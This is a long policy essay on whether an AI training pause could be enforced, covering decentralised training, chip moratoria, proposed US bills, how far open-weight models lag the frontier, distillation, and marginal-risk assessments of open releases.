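Monitors who look for large buildings won't find a training run that is spread across many small ones. Ordinary training is hard to spread out because the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, and internet connections are far too slow for that. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then send one another a compressed summary of what has changed, combine the results and continue.

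In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to pretrain INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Up to fourteen sites on three continents took part at once, each with eight H100s. In March 2026 another group published Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers' computers, and described it as the largest run of its kind. By the usual formula, that run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than half of what Meta used for the largest Llama 2.

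By early 2026, strangers on the internet could train a model on the scale of the one that started this argument, though such a run was still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's. Epoch AI had found a similar gap in late 2025. It estimated that decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold each year and frontier runs about fivefold, which would close the gap in around five years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thought much larger decentralised runs were technically possible but doubted that they would reach the frontier, mainly because of the resources someone would have to assemble. Growth from a very small starting point is usually quick, and it gets harder when each further step requires thousands more people to contribute expensive chips.

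Under the MIRI draft, none of INTELLECT-1's sites would have been large enough on its own to require registration. The draft addresses this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also prohibits research on decentralised training that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored sites, and it limits the memory of small clusters partly to make such training harder.

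A legal definition doesn't help anyone find the sites. A project that openly invites volunteers would be easy to find and shut down, and a secret one would have to recruit people without advertising. To match Grok 4's computation in a year, a secret project would need a thousand sites with 16 H100s each, even if they lost no time to slow connections. The chips alone would cost around half a billion dollars, and any one participant could expose the project. Smaller runs are more plausible. At the rate Epoch AI measured, decentralised projects would pass 10²⁵ FLOP around the spring of 2027. A run of that size would need only a dozen or two small sites, which are much easier to hide than a thousand.

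### Stopping the supply of chips

A simpler proposal, from early 2026, would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for the data centres that train models, through export controls and agreements with the manufacturers. Its author presents it as the answer to open models in particular. He argues that safety work at the leading laboratories gains at most a couple of years, because an open model with the same abilities and no reliable safeguards will follow. He doesn't believe that anyone can verify limits on software or on how people use their chips. Limits on chip production would be easier to verify, because a modern factory costs over $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on ASML's machines.

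A moratorium on chip production is easier to check than the MIRI scheme and avoids most of the inspections, but it leaves all the existing chips in place. The author admits that it wouldn't prevent training on existing clusters, and companies have already installed enough chips for many runs at the current frontier. He argues that small-scale cheating doesn't matter because a frontier run takes more than 50,000 chips, but that only rules out small groups, since the large companies already own that many.

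Scher and colleagues considered banning chip production but decided against it because chips have so many other uses. They would halt production only at factories that inspectors couldn't monitor. They also insist on finding existing chips. Even if new chips soon outnumbered these, the danger would depend on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A production ban would gradually reduce that number, since AI chips typically last only a few years, but improved methods might make each remaining chip more useful at least as quickly.

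The moratorium would cost trillions of dollars, by its author's estimate. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a similar but cheaper measure in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress has passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could continue training in their existing data centres.

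### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a halt to advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

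According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times the MIRI limit and about twelve times the computation used to train Llama 2. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 and Composer 2 are above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it.

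During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold. Sanders and Casar mention no exemption for open-weight models in their summary. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies would need government permission to develop or distribute such systems.

The bill's ban on modification could be very broad. As The Standard describes it, whether a modification is legal depends on the size of the model's original training, whereas the MIRI draft looks at the size of the later training. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is above the bill's threshold, as seems likely for a model of its size, an American who fine-tuned a downloaded copy for a few hours would be breaking the law. The job would use too little computation for a register of chips to reveal it, so the department could only find out from an informer, a published model or some other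 evidence.

The rule would still have some use. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their permission to operate. Few American businesses would take that risk to improve a chatbot. A company with Cursor's ambitions would have to stop, and it couldn't work in secret because it attracts customers by advertising what its models can do. That would leave hobbyists, criminals and anyone outside the United States. According to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Until those agreements and controls existed, an American department could monitor only part of the work that worries its supporters.

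### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some people who accept that adequate monitoring is possible think it would be worse than the problem. Nora Belrose raised the danger of tyranny in 2023, and her objection can now be applied to specific designs published since then. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could veto any decision of the technical body, and their inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run in the world. Officials would keep track of where researchers worked and question them about their research. The draft suggests that penalties may need to be severe.

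Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse parts of the scheme. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that does what the company wants, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses, restricts the publication of some nuclear research and controls exports. Narrow powers, openness and supervision by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

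How convincing this is depends on what one expects from AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence may be only years away will see a choice between concentrating power in the people who enforce the limits and concentrating it in a superintelligent AI, and may well prefer the first. To those who think it is a distant prospect, the limits are a real loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. The examples from other industries are also less reassuring about the limits on research than about the inspection of data centres, because meat inspectors, for instance, don't monitor what butchers read.

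The parts of the scheme intrude on different people. Registering clusters that cost half a million dollars affects companies, universities and a few rich enthusiasts. Most people who download open-weight models would never be inspected and could keep using and fine-tuning them. The restrictions on research directly affect thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, by limiting what they may publish and teach, while monitoring home computers would affect nearly everyone.

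A government could adopt only the first part, with a limit close to the frontier, and get a pause that is fairly easy to check and not very intrusive. It would have to accept that small groups would keep adapting released models without its knowledge, and that better methods would weaken the limit after a few years. As that happened, the pressure to add the other parts would grow. That pressure might never become very strong during a short pause, but Belrose's worry is much harder to dismiss if the pause is meant to last for decades.

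## Whether open models would catch up with a paused frontier

A group that hides from inspectors has to stay small, but the companies behind the best open-weight models operate openly. Moonshot, for example, trains in Beijing and advertises the results. According to the catch-up premise, if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped training stronger models while Moonshot and its rivals carried on, open models would soon match the models that the pause had prevented. Whether that is right depends on how far behind open models are and how fast they could improve with nobody ahead of them.

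### How to measure the gap

A single test says little about a model's general ability, and developers rarely run all their models on the same tests. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the index gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each model a capability *C*. The predicted score is

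σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where σ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores. On this scale GPT-4 had about 126 points in March 2023, and GPT-5 had 150 in August 2025.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones. Its May 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January.

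An open model's lag in months is counted from the date a closed model first reached its score, while its gap in points is the distance to the best closed model now. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. It trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6.1 points on the day it came out, and GPT-5.5 Pro by 7.8 points three days later.

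An average over many subjects can also hide a bigger gap in the ones that worry governments most. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of hacking test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier.

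The second kind of test was a 32-step simulated break-in to a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises than short tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill or couldn't sustain such a long task. Overall, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

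Other measurements fall in a similar range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at 4 to 8 months in December 2025, using other organisations' data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI has since compared models on hacking and on understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

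| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General usefulness | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
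| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has no obvious trend over this period. AISI saw it narrow on hacking, but three months later Epoch AI's figure was at the top of AISI's range. Over a longer period, the lag has clearly shrunk. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the first really capable open reasoning model followed four months later.

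### Models the public can't use

All these figures compare models that developers have released or at least let outsiders test. A laboratory may have a better model that nobody outside has seen, and it would still have that model during a pause.

METR's study of Anthropic includes rare data on unreleased models. Three of them had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores are part of the evidence that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. METR's estimate is a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would have supported the view that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the internal models'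 scores don't fit that view.

The estimate is uncertain, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Outsiders can't easily check the work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

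If METR is roughly right, public comparisons understate how far open models are behind the frontier, for two reasons. They leave out models that laboratories have not yet released. Also, the same lag in months represents more progress when the leaders speed up. If the leading company has been moving at twice the old speed, a follower four months behind would need eight months at the old speed to reach the leader's current level.

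Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large a lead their unreleased models usually give them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Open developers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories do more safety testing, which could add another month to the real gap.

The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether a pause also stops the release of finished models. If it stopped only new training, Anthropic could still release models it had already trained, and the public frontier would keep rising for some months. Open developers would have a larger gap to close, but they would also have stronger models to learn from.

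### Kimi K3

For a few days in July 2026, the gap appeared to have closed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The Wire China reports that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). No Chinese model had led that leaderboard before.

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three rival models had come out less than two months earlier. But as scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or the ability to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. None tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics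 problems, it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Epoch AI had not yet given Kimi K3 an index score, so scaling01 used the available benchmarks to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and tool use, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

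Both of these lags measure how long ago the leaders were at Kimi K3's current level. Someone planning a pause needs to know how long open developers would take to reach the leaders' current level. At the time, the strongest closed model known to outsiders was Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at about 161 points. If Moonshot stayed on its trend, it would reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos (90 per cent interval: 7.1 to 10.6 months). For Chinese developers as a group, the trend implied 11 months.

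So the backward lag of about five months became a forward lag of eight or nine, mostly because the leaders had just made an unusually large jump. AISI gives a similar warning about hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 had kept up with the fast progress up to February 2026, but says this doesn't predict whether open models will match the bigger jumps in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

This kind of forecast assumes that the leaders carry on as usual and that Moonshot keeps benefiting from their work, but a pause would change that.

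### Six months without the leaders

Suppose closed laboratories pause for six months while open developers continue. In scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot gains 13.8, or about 14 each. At that rate, a four-month lag is about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12).

If open models continue at full speed, they gain 7 points in six months and finish 2.3 points ahead of the paused frontier. At half speed, they gain 3.5 points and finish 1.2 points behind. But Epoch AI measured the actual gap at 8 points, so open models would start further behind than these figures assume.

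| Gap at the start | Speed of open models | Position after six months | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 points | 14 points a year | 2.3 points ahead | 4 months |
| 4.7 points | 7 points a year | 1.2 points behind | 8 months |
| 8 points | 14 points a year | 1 point behind | 7 months |
| 8 points | 7 points a year | 4.5 points behind | 14 months |

In the first case, the pause delays new capabilities by only four months, because open developers then produce them instead. In the other three, the delay lasts the full six months. A year-long pause would fall short in more cases, since open models would catch up before it ended in all but the last.

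The results are less precise than they appear in the table. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score was more than four points wide, so a lead of 2.3 points and a deficit of 1.2 are hard to tell apart. If the laboratories held models three months ahead of anything they had released, the starting gap would be about 3.5 points larger, and open models would take longer to catch up.

Open models would defeat a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter only by going past its limit, since the letter would have let any company train a model as good as GPT-4. The calculation also assumes that open models can pass the limit as quickly as they catch up to it, which is probably its weakest assumption.

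### What sets the followers' speed

A developer can improve its models with its own research, by copying methods others have found, or by training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much each of these could help a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now better known as Z.ai) were roughly in this position in 2025, when together they spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic.

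Of the three, only original research can take a company past the frontier, and it needs a lot of computing power. AI laboratories, including MiniMax and Zhipu, spend more on experiments than on training the models they release. Methods like the transformer also help large models most. DeepSeek has invented several useful techniques with relatively few chips. But Epoch AI points out that richer companies developed modern language models and reasoning models, and it doubts that poorer ones will innovate faster.

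A pause by the American laboratories wouldn't take away any of their rivals' chips, and it could indirectly give those rivals more. Chinese companies can rent chips through foreign cloud services, which would have spare chips to rent out if their biggest customers stopped training. Researchers whose work had stopped might also move to companies that were still training. Anyone writing the rules for a pause would need to consider both effects.

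Copying published or leaked methods is easier than inventing them, and just knowing that something works helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers made their own within months, some of them with far less computation. But a developer copying a method still has to find out the details and then run its own training, which might take three months. Epoch AI adds that large laboratories also copy small ones, because they read their papers.

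A pause would leave fewer new methods to copy, though the leaders' existing secrets could still leak. Anthropic evidently thinks these secrets are valuable. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the details risked handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

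Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed of the three. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train on. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors.

Six days after Kimi K3 came out, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. He said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable at industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in post-training, but it seems much too short to pretrain a model of that size on them. Even if the accusation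 is true, Fable can hardly account for most of Kimi K3's abilities.

Epoch AI thinks distillation might generally let a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. It admits that its evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, this reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than a hundred on one mathematics benchmark, but only severalfold on a set of science questions. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method.

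Distillation doesn't require much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model tends to do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and a small model can absorb only a limited amount. Distillation alone is also unlikely to produce a strong reasoning model, because the developer still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

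Distillation could continue during a pause that left existing products on the market, but the closed laboratories could slow it by catching more fraudulent accounts or by selling their best models only to customers they had checked. Stout argues that the laboratories are in the best position to do this because they can see who opens accounts, how customers pay and what they ask.

It seems likely, then, that open models would keep most of their speed until they caught up and lose much of it afterwards, because their developers would have nothing stronger to copy. Over six months, open models that started 4.7 points behind would catch up in four months and gain about 1.2 points in the last two at half speed, a lead too small to measure reliably. If they started 8 points behind, the gap Epoch AI measured, they wouldn't catch up within six months. The premise that open models would match a paused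 frontier within a year is therefore fairly convincing, but the premise that they would race past it is much less so.

There is a case for expecting open models to catch up further. Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, and scaling01 suggests that distillation is only one possible reason. Moonshot and Z.ai may have made good research choices, or concentrated on abilities that raise scores on the index. If good research explains most of the improvement, these laboratories would slow down less when the leaders stopped than if they depended mainly on distillation.

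### Who would have to join

A fairly small number of companies would do the catching up. About a dozen developers in three countries make the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI are American, Mistral is French, and the rest are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

Epoch AI has estimated the computation used to train several open models and some closed ones. The figures for closed models are speculative.

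| Model | Released | Weights | ECI | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 147.4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

The best evidence for the catch-up premise is that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, apparently with about an eleventh of the computation. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could have done Kimi K2.5's whole training run in 67 days at the speed assumed by Scher and colleagues, and they weren't sure that inspectors would notice a cluster of that size.

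The final training run is only part of the cost. Moonshot also had to pay for the experiments it used to decide what to run, and it made hundreds of smaller decisions that someone starting fresh would have to get right. Its next generation, Kimi K3, has nearly three times as many parameters. A hidden group might reproduce last year's open model, especially if somebody had published the training method, but it would have much more trouble making next year's.

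The premise thus depends mainly on whether these companies and their governments take part. An American law could stop Amazon and Meta as well as Anthropic. If China and France also joined, no developer known to have released near-frontier models would still be training stronger ones. The remaining work would be fine-tuning and hidden projects, which governments already struggle to monitor, but which start from existing models and have far less computing power.

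If China didn't join a pause, its developers would probably catch up within about a year. They would do so whether or not they published their weights, because they need chips, researchers and access to the leaders' ideas. Alibaba has released several of its strongest models only as a service, and a pause would have no more effect on those than on the open-weight Kimi models. To that extent, the argument is the older objection that one country won't stop while another carries on, and it doesn't depend on open weights.

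Open weights do make China's absence from a pause more damaging. Once Moonshot caught up, anyone could download its model, including people a closed laboratory would have turned away. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A pause by closed laboratories alone would give defenders more time to study existing models, but it would not delay open models in matching them.

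China might not refuse. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping gave a speech at a conference in Shanghai in which he told the audience to encourage open-source AI but also warned about the technology's advance. The Wire China suggests that limits on open models may now be necessary from Beijing's point of view. Chinese developers also have reasons to worry about an unrestricted race, because American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between the two countries may be widening.

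China would find it hard to accept a pause that froze every company at its current level, because Chinese companies would stay in second place permanently. A common limit would be easier to accept, because they could catch up to it and then stop. Their ability to catch up, which the argument against a pause treats as fatal, would then make a pause easier to agree on. However, the leading companies would have to wait several months for their rivals to reach the limit, and trust them to stop there.

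Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a related argument for more American open models. If the United States and China both had strong open models, their promises would be comparable, and China would have less reason to dismiss a proposed limit as an attack on its AI industry. He wants the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying such models. The point about symmetry is good, but the money would also speed up development at the companies that a pause has to restrain.

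### Whether open weights slow the frontier

Some people think open models already slow progress at the frontier. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". A company that spends billions on a new model expects to charge a high price for it. If a free model does nearly the same work a few months later, the company earns less and investors have less reason to fund the next one. Ball thought a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism".

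Ball meant this as a criticism, but someone who wants slower progress could take it as a recommendation. It would also undermine the catch-up premise in the long run, because open-model developers would have less progress to follow if they deprived frontier developers of money.

Stout, a critic of Ball, replies that competition from free products doesn't necessarily deter investment. Linux does many of the same things as Windows and costs nothing, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud computing business on it. Stout argues that free models are little threat to the developers of the best AI if customers keep paying for it, and that if customers stop, they have decided it isn't worth the price. This second possibility is close to what Ball predicted, though. Stout objects to calling it communism, but not to the idea that some frontier investment might become unprofitable.

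Free models have put pressure on prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between hundreds of AI systems. OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, though, since most people who use Claude don't get it there. AISI compared the costs of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

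The leaders' revenue growth has still accelerated. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. At that rate, revenue doubles every four months, so a company with a four-month lead over open models could double its sales before they caught up.

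Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that DeepSeek's R1 did almost no economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. If so, most of the growth Todd measured happened before the leading companies faced serious free competition, and their growth is only now being tested against it. But investors didn't seem discouraged in the autumn. Chan and Huamani report that, four months after Kimi K3's release, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation in history.

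None of this rules out a smaller effect. Todd himself thinks open models hold prices below what the leading companies' products are worth, so without them those companies might have had even more to spend on chips. So far, giving weights away has more visibly hurt the developers who do it. Hedlin reports that some open-weight companies struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a free model, and this would slow the followers rather than the leaders.

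But open models can also speed up frontier development. Tunguz, an investor, describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead, open ones catch up and "the whole market moves faster". A company that has only a few months to charge a premium may decide to build its next model sooner. Open developers also publish methods that help other laboratories, including closed ones. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is one of the best models at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Any laboratory can use it to get more out of its experiments.

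Open weights could slightly speed up or slightly slow down progress at the frontier. The data don't support a large slowdown.

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, has proposed a law that would make the competition far more severe. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asks Amodei to call for a law requiring every AI model a company offers to the public to have open weights from the day of its release. Gold thinks any other attempt to slow the frontier through regulation will end up protecting the large companies, because they would help write complicated rules that only they could afford to follow. His own rule is simple, and he claims there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

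Requiring companies to release the weights of their frontier models would probably reduce the money for frontier training more than today's open models do. Rivals could sell the same model the next day without having paid to develop it, unless the law let companies attach conditions like Moonshot's, which require large resellers to reach an agreement with the company. But the requirement would also eliminate the lag between closed and open models. Defenders would lose the time they now have to prepare, and any company with enough chips could start post-training from the best released model.

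The law also has an obvious loophole, because Gold would exempt models that a company trains for its own use or for research. A laboratory could stop selling its best model and use it to develop the next one. METR found Anthropic's staff using unreleased models in this way. The laboratory would earn less from customers and would have to persuade investors to fund it in the meantime, but they might well agree if they expected the next model to be worth far more.

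## How much one more release changes

Publishing a model gives attackers almost nothing new if people can already download one just as good. A developer can then argue that withholding it would achieve nothing, and Nick Clegg defended Llama 2 in roughly this way when he pointed out that others were releasing models all the time. But if the equivalent is not yet public and somebody will probably publish it soon, withholding the model keeps that capability from attackers until the other one arrives, and a few months may be enough to fix a lot of software.

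### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point. The paper came out while the US Commerce Department was preparing a report on open weights for the President. Kapoor and colleagues complained that people blamed open models for dangers that existed anyway. A model that can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

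"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing a release and applies them to attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities, software flaws that let intruders in.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
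3. Establish the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot such users, since looking for flaws is often legitimate.
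5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their advantage in tools, will invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. It reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, there were already victims, and good defences seemed hard to find. Assessing marginal risk therefore doesn't always favour release.

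Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it hasn't shown that open models add to it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models.

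### What the comparisons found

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models unusually thoroughly before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for misuse performed against o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, this version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower than o3 on the others.

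Among open models, gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though usually not by much. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on one test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on another. On a third, the difference from all three rival models was within the margin of error, and it was clearly better only on the fourth. Outside testers scored it 3 to 5 points above R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

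The rival open models had not received the same training for misuse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do, so the real margin was probably smaller still. OpenAI made the assessment and wanted to publish the model, but this flaw weakened its case for release by making the model look further ahead of its rivals.

Models can be strong even when the margin is small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models of that summer, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found that the models were still far behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures.

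Written tests may also be a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and one of the two groups could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with certain safety filters switched off.

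The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to establish much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

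This trial compared people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone, so it did not directly measure the marginal risk of open weights. But the participants with AI could use some of the strongest closed models of the time, and open models from the same summer would probably not have helped them more. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about what novices could have done with gpt-oss, though it doesn't establish what experts could do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before.

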